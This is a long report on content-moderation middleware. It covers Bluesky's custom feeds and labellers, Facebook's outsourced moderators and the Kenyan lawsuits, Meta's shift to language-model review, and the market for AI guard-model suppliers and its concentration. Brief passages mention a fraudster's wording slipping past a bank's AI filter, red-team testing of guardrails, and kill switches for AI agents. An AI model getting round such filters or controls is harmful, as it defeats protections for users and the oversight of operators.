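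### The curators who never came

The Internet Content Rating Association tried something similar in the early 2000s, and Keller used its failure as a warning. The association wanted people to control what they saw on the web through browser settings, with help from outside curators they trusted. A churchgoer might subscribe to her church's list of sites to block. Somebody else might block most sexual content but add a list from Planned Parenthood so health information still got through.

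No curators volunteered. Rating websites was hard and thankless even when the web was much smaller, and the association gave curators no way to earn money from it. Keller acknowledges that much has changed since then. But the association was asking volunteers to judge an endless supply of material, and better technology would not have made that work more attractive.

### How platforms closed their interfaces

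Some suppliers built working products but then lost access to the platform. Power Ventures let people read several social networks in one place. Facebook sued, arguing that the service broke criminal hacking laws, and put it out of business. In 2020 researchers at New York University made a browser extension that recorded the political adverts shown to volunteers. Facebook threatened to block it because it could also access posts by the volunteers' friends. The privacy concern was real, but it also gave Facebook a respectable reason to keep outsiders away.

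Twitter once let other companies build their own apps for reading it, which could have served as middleware, but Maréchal noted in 2021 that this was no longer possible. Block Together, which started in 2015, let users share lists of accounts to block, until Twitter removed the function for exporting the lists. Block Party helped people who were being harassed to block or mute many accounts at once, and earned income from a paid version alongside its free one. After Twitter started charging for access to its interface, Block Party lost its access, shut the tool down and moved into privacy software.

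Ethan Zuckerman, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to build a browser extension that would empty a Facebook user's feed by unfollowing every friend, group and page. In May 2024 he filed *Zuckerman v. Meta* in California to settle the legal position before anyone could sue him. He argued that Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, also protects people who make filtering tools. A federal judge dismissed the case that November because Zuckerman had not yet built the extension. He was free to sue again, but other developers still did not know whether they could safely build such a tool.

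Companies sometimes open their platforms to outside developers when they expect to gain from it. Hogg and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which had about a dozen apps in 2007, all made by Apple or under contract to it. Apple let in other developers when it saw the demand, and their apps made the phone more valuable. Critics later accused Apple of charging those developers too much, and the European Union ordered it to allow rival app stores. A supplier that depends on a platform company's goodwill can therefore lose its market or its profits when the company's interests change.

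### Bluesky

Bluesky is the largest test so far of middleware on a platform that allows it. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, originally funded it to develop an open system for Twitter, and it later became a separate social network. Since 2023 anyone has been able to create a custom feed, a program that selects and orders posts, and offer it to other users. A feed might collect posts about gardening, for example, or show only news from a list of checked organisations.

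In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected data on 88,302 of these feeds, made by 41,955 people, and interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-making tools. Because Bluesky does not reveal who reads a feed, they counted the people who had "liked" it as its subscribers. Some people presumably read feeds without liking them, so the real audiences may be larger.

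| Subscribers | Share of feeds with at least one subscriber |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 77.0% |
| 11–100 | 20.2% |
| 101–1,000 | 2.5% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.2% (121 feeds) |

Another 39,233 feeds, or 44% of the total, had no subscribers. The rest had a median of 3 subscribers, and the largest had 50,757. The researchers checked up to 500 of the latest posts in each feed, and in 78.8% of all feeds no subscriber had liked or replied to any of them.

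A feed can succeed with a small audience. Many creators made their first feeds for themselves, and a feed that helps a dozen fans of an obscure board game find one another has served its purpose. But Fukuyama wanted middleware to reduce the power of the big platforms, and a feed with three subscribers is too small to do that.

Zhou and colleagues describe two kinds of creator. Some set up a feed and leave it alone, while others look after a community by welcoming newcomers and dealing with disputes. Posts attracted a median of about 12 likes, reposts and replies in feeds where the creator posted, compared with fewer than 2 in other feeds. An active creator may draw people in, but creators may also lose interest in feeds that nobody uses. Staying active takes considerable work. One creator had sent thousands of messages inviting people to try Bluesky's feeds, and admitted this was not sustainable.

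Nearly all the creators were unpaid. The most successful advertising described in the interviews was on one of the largest news feeds on Bluesky, whose creator estimated earning $2,000 to $3,000 in a year and gave about half of it away. Adverts made up roughly 2% of the feed's posts. Most feeds could not do the same because they work by matching keywords, and as one creator pointed out, anybody can copy such a feed and leave out the adverts.

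Tool developers have higher costs. One of the two developers hosted thousands of feeds and paid for the servers mostly with donations from about 150 supporters. Bluesky once contributed $1,000, which lasted a couple of months. Use of the network then surged around the US elections, and donations no longer covered the server costs. Maréchal's question about who would pay still had no good answer, even though the platform charged suppliers nothing for access.

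The tools also created a new kind of concentration. Earlier research that Zhou and colleagues cite found that one tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of custom feeds in 2024. Only three of the 24 creators they interviewed had built their own systems, and many of the others struggled with the pattern-matching rules the tools rely on. Thousands of people could choose what went into their feeds, but only within limits set by the developers of a few tools. The legal scholar Madhavi Singh, whose work ProMarket reports, expects middleware to become concentrated unless regulation prevents it.

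Bluesky kept important advantages over outside developers. Its Discover feed could learn from what people clicked and viewed, while outside developers saw little more than public likes and replies. Bluesky has begun to share more of this data, and one creator said that this made serious recommendation work possible for the first time. Bluesky also controls what newcomers see, and many people never look beyond the default feed. Custom feeds have no prominent place in the sign-up process, and another creator complained that the list of suggested feeds had not changed in two years.

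Shortly before Zhou and colleagues finished their paper, a personalised feed called For You became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. They saw this as a sign that the most popular feeds reproduce the centralised algorithms that middleware was supposed to replace. It is also a success for middleware, because an outsider built a feed that people preferred to thousands of others and can drop at any time. Fukuyama's argument was about who chooses the feed, though the choice itself may disappoint critics of engagement-driven feeds.

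Bluesky may also have influenced a larger rival. Hogg and colleagues report that Meta's Threads announced user-created feeds in late 2024, after Bluesky's users had praised theirs.

### Outside moderators on Bluesky

Bluesky also lets outsiders moderate, which is closer to what an AI filter does. They can run labellers, which are services that attach tags such as "rude" or "porn" to posts or accounts. Users choose whether to hide posts with a given tag, see a warning first or ignore the tag. Bluesky's own labeller applies to everyone by default, but users have to find and subscribe to any others.

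In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) evaluated Bluesky's own labeller, which applied 18.3 million labels in 2025. The researchers agreed with its decisions on 83.7% of a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. But in a second sample of 1,000 random posts, it had labelled only 22% of those they considered harmful. It labelled pornography within seconds, while the median delay for rudeness was more than eight days.

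These results suggest plenty of room for other moderators, although the researchers used their own judgement of what is harmful. Some outside labellers have found a role. One creator interviewed by Zhou and colleagues runs a popular service that labels AI-generated images. But Hogg and colleagues report that volunteer teams struggled with the number of requests, and that some broke up after internal disagreements. There is also no simple tool for building a labeller, as there is for feeds, so people who can't code have to ask for help.

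Some of Bluesky's moderation is mandatory. The company runs separate labellers for Germany, Turkey, Brazil, India and Russia to comply with national law, and users who connect from those countries cannot change the settings. Singh and colleagues found that the German, Turkish and Brazilian labellers had issued only 115 labels in total, and the Indian and Russian ones none. A platform can evidently combine a few mandatory rules with many optional ones, at least while governments ask for little.

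### What carries over to AI

Technical feasibility is a much smaller problem for AI middleware than for social media middleware. A chatbot filter has to read one conversation at a time, and Uber's filter already does this in about a tenth of a second. In 2021, Fukuyama was unsure whether small suppliers could use AI to sort through a platform's content. Guard models make errors, but they have since made this sorting much easier for text.

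Guard models that read policies also reduce the kind of work that defeated the Internet Content Rating Association. A church can write down its rules and have a guard model apply them to each answer, instead of rating millions of web pages. Somebody still has to revise the rules and deal with complaints, which is the work that wore out Bluesky's volunteers. If many churches and charities use the same guard model, Keller's worry about uniform judgements applies again.

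The problem of friends' data is also smaller with chatbots, because most chats involve one person and a machine. But people tell chatbots about their relatives and colleagues, and an AI agent that can read its user's email will see messages from people who never agreed to any filter. The user's own privacy is more at risk than on Bluesky, where feeds are built from public posts, because a chatbot filter may read about debts, illnesses and failing marriages. Running the filter on the user's own computer would avoid giving this information to another company, and some capable open-weight models are small enough for that.

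Some of the harm to other people carries over from social media to AI chat. Hogg and colleagues point out that hiding abusive posts from their target does little good if everyone else can still see them. Nobody else sees a private chat, so a lax filter mostly concerns only the user when the subject is swearing or religion. But a user who wants help with fraud can harm others, and a filter chosen by that user won't prevent it.

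Access remains as difficult for outside filters as it was on Facebook and Twitter. The company that runs a chatbot can refuse a filter, charge a high price for access or change the terms after people rely on it. Even a cooperative company could keep an advantage, as Bluesky does with its click data, because only its own filter could use the model's internal activations.

Chatbot users can switch services more easily than Facebook users, because they lose little more than saved conversations and settings and don't leave friends behind. A chatbot that allowed outside filters could therefore win customers from one that did not, if enough people wanted them.

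Bluesky gives little reason to expect strong demand for AI value filters, or to think that users would pay for them. A filter for individuals would probably need a sponsor, such as a church or a patients' charity, or a volunteer willing to maintain it for years. Losing a filter could also do more harm than losing a gardening feed. A recovering gambler who relies on one to keep betting tips out of a chatbot's answers may not notice straight away that it has stopped working.

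## What happened when platforms outsourced content moderation?

Facebook has paid outside companies to moderate posts since 2012. Those companies apply rules that Facebook writes, whereas Bluesky's feed makers and labellers choose their own rules and mostly work unpaid. Facebook's arrangement is a closer precedent than Bluesky's for a bank that buys a filter, because in both cases the business picks the supplier and its users have no say.

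By 2020 outsourced moderation was a large industry. NYU Stern's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020) reported that 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, about 10,000 moderated YouTube and other Google products, and 1,500 moderated Twitter. Outside contractors employed the vast majority of Facebook's 15,000.

### Who judged the posts

Facebook's contract with Cognizant, an American technology services company, is one of the best documented. Facebook wrote the rules, and Cognizant hired people in Phoenix and Tampa to apply them, reportedly for $15 an hour. Moderators looked at each post and decided which rule, if any, it broke.

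Newton (2019), in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, interviewed a dozen current and former Cognizant employees in Phoenix. One made more than 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook picked 50 or 60 of those decisions at random for a second Cognizant employee to check. Facebook staff then checked some of the second employee's verdicts to produce an accuracy score. A moderator could be fired for a handful of errors in a week.

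Cognizant hired and managed the moderators, but Facebook still set the rules. Moderators had to apply those rules even when they thought them foolish.

In practice, the score measured whether moderators agreed with auditors. One moderator told Newton that if he and the auditor both let through an obvious offer of heroin, the decision counted as correct. A moderator who caught something the auditors usually missed would lose points for a correct decision.

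Cognizant's Florida site averaged about 92% accuracy against a target of 98%, Business Insider reported, citing documents seen by The Verge. Individual moderators' scores were unreliable because auditors checked so few posts. With a weekly sample of 55 posts, a moderator who agreed with the auditors 98% of the time would miss a 98% target in about three weeks out of ten by chance.

### Why platforms hired contractors

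Platforms had good reasons to outsource. Users and automatic screening flagged more than three million items a day on Facebook alone, or 200 for each of its 15,000 moderators. A platform growing quickly in a new country needs people who read the language, and a contractor with an office there can hire them sooner. Contractors can also run night shifts, and the platform can cut contract staff when it needs fewer moderators.

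Accenture became the largest of these contractors. A 2021 New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Irish Times as *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*, found that Accenture employed more than a third of Facebook's moderators. Facebook paid Accenture at least $500 million a year for moderation and other services, and had used at least ten consulting and staffing firms since 2012. Facebook probably could not have recruited that many people as quickly by itself.

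NYU Stern still considered the number of moderators "grossly inadequate" and called on platforms to double it and end outsourcing. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had admitted that moderators got more than one decision in ten wrong, which at three million items a day meant more than 300,000 mistakes daily. Hiring the same people directly would not have corrected those mistakes, since Facebook already wrote the rules and checked the auditors, but it would have made it clearer who was responsible for them.

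### Secrecy and Cognizant's exit

Everyone Newton interviewed had signed an agreement not to discuss the work, or even to acknowledge that Facebook was Cognizant's client. The agreements had legitimate purposes, such as protecting moderators from angry users and keeping users' personal information private. But they also made it hard for outsiders to learn that a site was missing its accuracy target or that its staff were falling ill.

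Facebook's contract with Cognizant was worth $200 million over two years, according to CRN's *Cognizant Getting $200M From Facebook To Moderate Violent Content*. In late 2019, after months of bad publicity, Cognizant announced that it was leaving content moderation. CRN's *Cognizant Laying Off 6,000 As It Exits Content Moderation Business* reports that Cognizant also set aside $5 million for technology to automate the work. Facebook told Business Insider that it respected the decision and would add moderators at a Texas site run by another contractor, Genpact. Cognizant's departure therefore did little to change how Facebook moderated posts.

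In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a class action by American moderators who worked for its contractors and said the job had damaged their mental health. The settlement covered more than 10,000 people, each of whom was to receive at least $1,000. Facebook also agreed to provide counselling, according to *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT, an Australian university. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement did not decide whether a platform is legally responsible for a contractor's staff.

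### Kenya

Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa from Nairobi (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). In 2022 a former moderator, Daniel Motaung, sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, in Kenya. His complaints included poor conditions, irregular pay and dismissal for trying to form a union (The Standard, *Court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*).

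Another 185 moderators sued in March 2023 after losing their jobs at Sama. They said they lost them for trying to organise a union, and that Majorel, the contractor that took over the work, then blacklisted them, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. They are seeking $1.6 billion.

Meta replied that it had no activities in Kenya and was not the moderators' direct employer. A Kenyan labour court ruled in April 2023 that Meta could face trial anyway. Settlement talks collapsed that October, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling, as ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports. These decisions allow the moderators to sue Meta in Kenya but do not establish that Meta owes them anything.

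The dispute was still going on in November 2026. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports a complaint by The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, that outsourcing leaves workers pursuing the contractor while another company benefits. A contractor can blame the targets set by its client, which can deny ever employing the workers. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports that thirty more former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings (roughly $28 million).

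Sama's office also exposed Meta to a lawsuit over the content of Facebook posts. In 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, a viral Facebook post accused a chemistry professor, Meareg Amare, of links to a rebel party. Three weeks after the first post against him, gunmen killed him outside his home. His son and others sued Meta in Kenya, alleging that its algorithms had amplified hateful posts. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the High Court accepted the case because moderators in Nairobi were reviewing Facebook posts when the petition was filed in December 2022. Sama stopped that work three months later. The case was due back in court on November 12, 2026, for arguments over new evidence.

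Platforms have tended to protect speakers of smaller languages poorly. NYU Stern linked weak moderation to ethnic and religious violence in countries such as Myanmar and Ethiopia. Until recently, Meta's systems covered around 80 languages, about as many as are spoken in Ethiopia alone. A moderator for a small language costs as much to employ as one for a large language but protects fewer users. Contractors also have no reason to hire speakers of languages the client hasn't requested.

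More moderators would not have solved everything in Ethiopia, because no contractor could have changed how Facebook chose to handle inciting posts. Gathimba writes that the company preferred "soft actions" to removing them because it wanted to protect its measures of engagement.

### Ghana and Spain

Similar disputes followed elsewhere. In 2025 lawyers began preparing claims in Ghana for people who had moderated Meta's content in Accra for Majorel, by then owned by the French outsourcing group Teleperformance. In 2024 a Barcelona court ruled that a moderator's mental illness was work-related. The moderator worked for a contractor, a local subsidiary of the Canadian company Telus. Telus cut about 2,000 jobs in Barcelona in 2025, after Meta ended its contract.

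### Sama's work for OpenAI

Sama also helped to build an AI safety filter. In late 2021 OpenAI hired the company to label passages of text that described sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI used the labels to train a classifier to keep such text out of ChatGPT's answers and the training data for later models.

A *Time* magazine investigation of the project in January 2023 found that the contracts were worth about $200,000 and that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the Kenyan labellers took home less than $2 an hour. Sama pulled out in February 2022, eight months early, after collecting images, some of them illegal in the United States, for a related OpenAI project. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication.

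The makers of guard models depend on similar work, because someone has to decide which examples are harmful before a model can learn to recognise them. People don't have to label every message, so this work should expose far fewer of them to harmful material than moderating posts does. But some of it is just as unpleasant. RMIT quotes a man who tested safety guardrails for Meta and spent "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile".

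After Sama stopped moderating content in 2023, it concentrated on labelling data for AI, according to Tech-ish. Meta was a major client for that work too, and in April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta was ending a contract. That was more than four times as many as it had laid off when it left moderation. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama tried to negotiate without success, and that Kenya's whole AI outsourcing sector depends on a handful of large American clients.

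Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after an investigation by two Swedish newspapers. Sama's workers had told the newspapers that they labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses, including footage of people undressing and using the toilet. Meta said that Sama "don't meet our standards", which Sama disputes, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Workers at other contractors could easily conclude that speaking to a journalist might lead to a thousand colleagues losing their jobs, although the timing doesn't prove that Meta was punishing anyone for talking.

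### AI takes over from the contractors

Platforms are now replacing many contractors with AI. In May 2025 Meta said that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, and that it was using them to clear posts that almost certainly broke no rule (Connecticut Public, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, 2025). In March 2026 it announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside vendors, which it didn't name, and strengthen its own staff and systems (Meta, 2026).

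By June 2026, language models at Meta had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle. Meta wanted to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes the plan as a replacement of staff. The share of requests automated is not the same as the share of jobs replaced, because the cases left for people are likely to be harder and take longer.

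The change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, but Meta says its reason is quality. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, its AI systems caught twice as much forbidden content as human review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The gains across Meta's content policies are smaller, with its language models making 13% fewer errors than people and catching 10% more violations.

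Meta ran these tests itself. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. That is probably a better standard than the one Cognizant's moderators faced, but it still measures agreement with Meta's own reviewers. Some Meta employees told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts, and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

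Meta also says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. If they work well in all of them, this would be a large improvement for people whose languages the contractors never covered. But a system can accept text in a language without classifying it accurately. ShieldGemma, for example, flagged none of the misinformation prompts in Igbo. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues say the new systems could reduce wrongful removals and give users better explanations, but they also warn of risks. They co-chair the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions.

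RMIT reports that more than a thousand people in Dublin stood to lose their jobs in July 2026, including 720 at a contractor that did moderation and AI training. TikTok planned to cut 300 jobs there, mostly in safety work. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that some of TikTok's dismissed moderators are fighting back.

AI isn't replacing all of these moderators. TikTok said it might hand some work to "business partnerships", and *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that platforms are moving part of the work from Ireland and Spain to other places. A moderator in Dublin may lose a job to a language model or to a cheaper contractor abroad, and an announcement about "the latest technological innovations" doesn't specify which.

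### Would a software supplier be more independent?

A company that sells a filter can serve many clients with the same product, so it can turn one away more easily than Sama could turn away Meta. But a supplier's refusal protects the public only if the client can't easily find another supplier. Cognizant had plenty of other business and stopped moderating for Facebook, but Facebook gave the work to Genpact. A bank that loses its filter supplier can also replace it easily, by downloading an open-weight guard model the same day.

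A deployer can also influence a supplier without threatening to leave. Suppose the bank writes the policy for a guard model and its compliance department labels the test cases. If the department wrongly believes that a general explanation of share prices counts as financial advice, the guard model that blocks such explanations will score highest. A supplier whose model correctly allows them will lose the contract to one that agrees with the bank. This is the same problem as in the heroin example, except that software replaces the human moderator.

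Suppliers of fixed-category guard models make more of the judgements themselves, because they decide what counts as hate or self-harm before offering the product to banks. A bank can still choose which categories to switch on and, in many products, how strictly to apply them.

Outsiders can test software much more easily than they can test a contractor's staff. Researchers can download a guard model and run it on a thousand conversations, as Zhang, He and colleagues did for *SafePyramid*. Nobody outside Facebook could have run a similar test on a thousand moderators in Phoenix who had promised not to say whom they worked for. The advantage is smaller when the filter runs only on the supplier's machines, or when a bank using it has written its own policy and keeps that policy secret. Outsiders may then know how the filter performs in general but not how it affects the bank's customers.

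Software suppliers may also lose their biggest clients, as the moderation contractors did. The models Meta is using to replace human reviewers learned partly from those reviewers' decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta first used Google's Gemini for moderation, then told its staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A deployer that logs every verdict from a filter it buys has much of the data it needs to train its own, if its contract allows that. Most banks wouldn't bother, but a supplier's largest clients might.

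## How concentrated would the suppliers become?

A filter supplier that could lose its largest customers has good reason to sell itself to a bigger company, and many have done so. Between August 2024 and September 2025, eight established security companies announced that they were buying start-ups that protect AI systems, and the buying continued in 2026. Investors still fund new suppliers, and a bank can still download a filter for free. But a company that controls the model, the cloud or the bank's security software can steer the bank towards its own filter, so counting suppliers isn't enough to judge how concentrated the market is.

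### Today's sellers

The sellers fall into four groups, although Google and OpenAI belong to more than one.

| Group | Examples | What the buyer pays | Does it work with rivals' models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Amazon, Google | Amazon charges for its filter | Yes, if the same cloud hosts them |
| Security companies | Check Point, CrowdStrike, Cloudflare | Often part of a larger security contract | Usually |
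| Model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI's moderation service is free; Anthropic's filters come with its models | OpenAI's service can check any text; Anthropic's filters cover its own models |
| Independent and open-source projects | Guardrails AI, ROOST, open-weight guard models | Often nothing, apart from the cost of computing | Yes, if the filter needs only text |

Ansari contrasts Amazon, which charges for its filter, with OpenAI, which gives its moderation service away. Amazon rents out computing power and other companies' models, so a filter is another product it can sell. OpenAI earns its money from its models, and presumably loses little by checking text for free if this makes customers more comfortable using them. An independent supplier has no model business to fund a free filter, so it has to offer something OpenAI's service doesn't, such as enforcing the bank's own rule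 against recommending shares.

Many of the free filters also come from large companies, including Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. ROOST, a non-profit that started in 2025 with support from Google, OpenAI and others, gives away online safety tools and helped OpenAI test gpt-oss-safeguard. A bank can keep using a guard model it has downloaded even if the developer stops updating it, but somebody else would then have to maintain it.

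An independent filter has a clear advantage for a bank that runs chatbots on two clouds, because it can apply the same policy to both. Ansari found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all filter content, but in four different ways, so the bank can't simply copy its settings from one provider to another.

### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

A cloud company can add safeguards to another company's model, and the model's developer can't remove them. For example, Google runs its own scan for child abuse images on pictures sent to Anthropic's models. According to Ansari, Google also keeps customers' prompts and the models' answers for 60 days when they use certain powerful models on its cloud, including several of Anthropic's, regardless of Anthropic's own data retention policy.

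Regulators may welcome this second layer, since it still works if the developer's own safeguards fail. The bank has less reason to, because it can't configure the cloud's extra safeguards, appeal against them, or learn about them from the developer's documents alone. The same model may also refuse a customer's question on one cloud and answer it on another.

A few cloud providers could therefore set rules for many models. If the bank switches to another developer's model to escape an overly strict filter, it may encounter the same filter because both models run on the same cloud.

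Ansari studied four companies and left out Microsoft's Azure, reasoning that it mostly repackages OpenAI's service. Leaving it out probably understates the power of cloud providers, because Azure also runs its own filter, as the developers of the care assistant for older adults discovered.

### Acquisitions since 2024

In 2025, Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* listed eight purchases of AI security start-ups, worth about $2.5 billion in total. At least six more followed in 2026. The table gives Forrester's prices for the first eight deals.

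| Announced or reported | Buyer | Company bought | Price, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million (estimate) |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million |
| May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million |
| September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million |
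| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Undisclosed |
| August 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | – |
| August 2026 | Fortinet | Virtue AI | – |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Opaque Systems | – |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | $400 million (press report) |
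| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | $95 million (press report) |

Several of these start-ups sold filters. According to Check Point, Lakera's product checks a model's inputs and outputs, and the documents and tool data the model draws on, in more than 100 languages. SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026) reports that Virtue AI also protects systems while they run. According to CBINEWS's *CrowdStrike收购两家AI安全初创，据报耗资4.95亿美元* (2026), Fiddler blocks malicious prompts and harmful answers, and says this adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request. That would meet the 100-millisecond limit Uber set for its own filter.

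Others sold related products. Promptfoo and Dreadnode look for weaknesses before a system goes into use. Enkrypt AI adds security and compliance tools to Anaconda's software for developers, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). Opaque uses hardware to protect sensitive data while an AI system works on it (Kovacs, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, 2026).

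So far the purchases have changed who owns the products more than how many there are. The eight companies on Forrester's list each bought a different start-up, so there are roughly as many sellers as before, but with richer owners. CrowdStrike, however, has agreed to buy three of the companies in the table for a reported total of $755 million. The two deals it announced in November had not yet closed, according to *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026).

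The type of buyer matters too. Fiddler works with agents built with Amazon's and Google's tools, and CrowdStrike has good reason to preserve that compatibility because its own customers use models from many developers. A model developer that buys a supplier has less reason to help customers who use its rivals' models.

Promptfoo is the clearest test of this. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it, and that it would remain open source and keep serving its customers. OpenAI (2026) also promised to continue the open-source project, but said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. OpenAI could keep these promises and still release the best new features only on Frontier.

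### What favours large suppliers

A supplier that checks more messages is likely to see new attacks sooner. Suppose a fraudster finds a wording that gets past the filter at one bank. A supplier with 200 banks as customers can update the filter for all of them after the first report, whereas a supplier with two banks may not learn of the attack until much later. CrowdStrike plans to use weaknesses found by Dreadnode's simulated attacks to advise customers of another of its products. Published research also helps small suppliers keep up, but only with attacks that somebody has already discovered.

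Bundling gives large companies another advantage. Forrester told corporate security chiefs that AI protection would come with the firewalls and monitoring software they already use, so they wouldn't need to piece together separate products. CrowdStrike, for example, announced a switch that lets customers stop an AI agent, cut off its network access and prevent it from restarting. A company that sells only a filter has to persuade a customer to sign a second contract and make the two products work together.

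A supplier may struggle to sell a bank a second contract even if its filter is better than the one the bank already has. If the bank's chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests each day, a filter that catches 95% of them stops 50 more than one that catches 90%. But the bank sees the price of the second contract immediately, while it may never find out about most of those 50 requests.

Buying procedures also favour established companies. A bank normally checks a new supplier's finances and security before sharing customer data with it, and a company already on its approved list has passed those checks. Resellers narrow the choice further. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) quotes an executive at Presidio, a reseller that is trying to distinguish start-ups with lasting value from those that offer only a narrow feature.

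Legal and technical requirements add costs that a large company can spread over more customers. Forrester thinks some start-ups sold themselves partly because they couldn't build or hire enough to satisfy every country's rules on where data and services must be located. Even Anthropic relies on a bigger company to meet some requirements. Ansari notes that Anthropic offers FedRAMP High, a demanding US government security standard, through Amazon's government cloud.

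Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, expects some types of AI security product to survive on their own and others to become features of larger platforms (Zorz, 2026, *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*). A filter for a standard list of harms seems an obvious candidate to become a feature, because many companies can offer one and buyers have trouble telling them apart.

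### What keeps small suppliers in business

Starting a filter company is still fairly easy. A newcomer can adapt an open-weight guard model instead of training one from scratch, and many of these models run on a single graphics card. The newcomer can then focus on customers the large companies serve badly. The team behind the Polish filter Guard did something similar, building partly on another supplier's free framework.

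A supplier's specialised knowledge can matter more than its size. A filter for a Polish bank has to detect Polish insults and apply Polish rules on financial advice, and a company that supports 100 languages may have tested few of them thoroughly. *BabelSafe* found large differences between guard models on disguised requests that broke particular countries' rules. But a supplier for a small language has few customers to share its costs, so it may need a government grant or need to charge more.

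Investors evidently think there is room for more companies. On September 3, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reported one of the larger funding rounds in the field. The same day, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) described a new company that checks AI agents' plug-ins and other add-ons for malicious instructions and excessive permissions.

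Investors in start-ups often profit by selling to a larger company, so this money doesn't guarantee lasting competition. Promptfoo raised $18.4 million in July 2025, at a reported valuation of $86 million, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. It agreed to join OpenAI eight months later.

Free software doesn't guarantee variety either, since most of Bluesky's feed makers ended up using the same tool. If hundreds of small filter companies all adapted the same guard model, the bank could choose among many sellers but might get much the same judgements from each.

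### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares, in per cent:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Ten firms with 10% of the market each give an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000. Five firms with hypothetical shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% give 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 2,650. A monopoly gives 10,000. Squaring the shares gives larger firms more weight, so the index depends on the leader's 40% share as well as the number of firms.

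The US Merger Guidelines, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023 and kept when the administration changed in 2025, treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, though the companies can try to prove otherwise.

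When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*. In the five-firm market, a merger of the two smallest firms would add 200 points and bring the index to 2,850, so the presumption would apply. A merger of two of the ten equal firms would also add 200 points, but bring the index to only 1,200.

The index is poor at detecting the kind of consolidation now under way. If a firewall company that has never sold an AI filter buys a filter supplier, the index for filters doesn't change, even if the new owner includes the filter in every firewall contract. CrowdStrike's purchase of Fiddler might raise it a little, because CrowdStrike has already bought Pangea. If Fiddler and Pangea each had 5% of the market, the deal would add only 50 points, too few to trigger the presumption.

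Real market shares would be hard to calculate. A filter that comes with a firewall may have no separate price, and a free one has no revenue. Suppose a free filter checks half of all messages, and five paid filters with equal revenue check 10% each. The index is 3,000 if shares are measured by messages but 2,000 if they are measured by revenue, because revenue shares exclude the most widely used filter.

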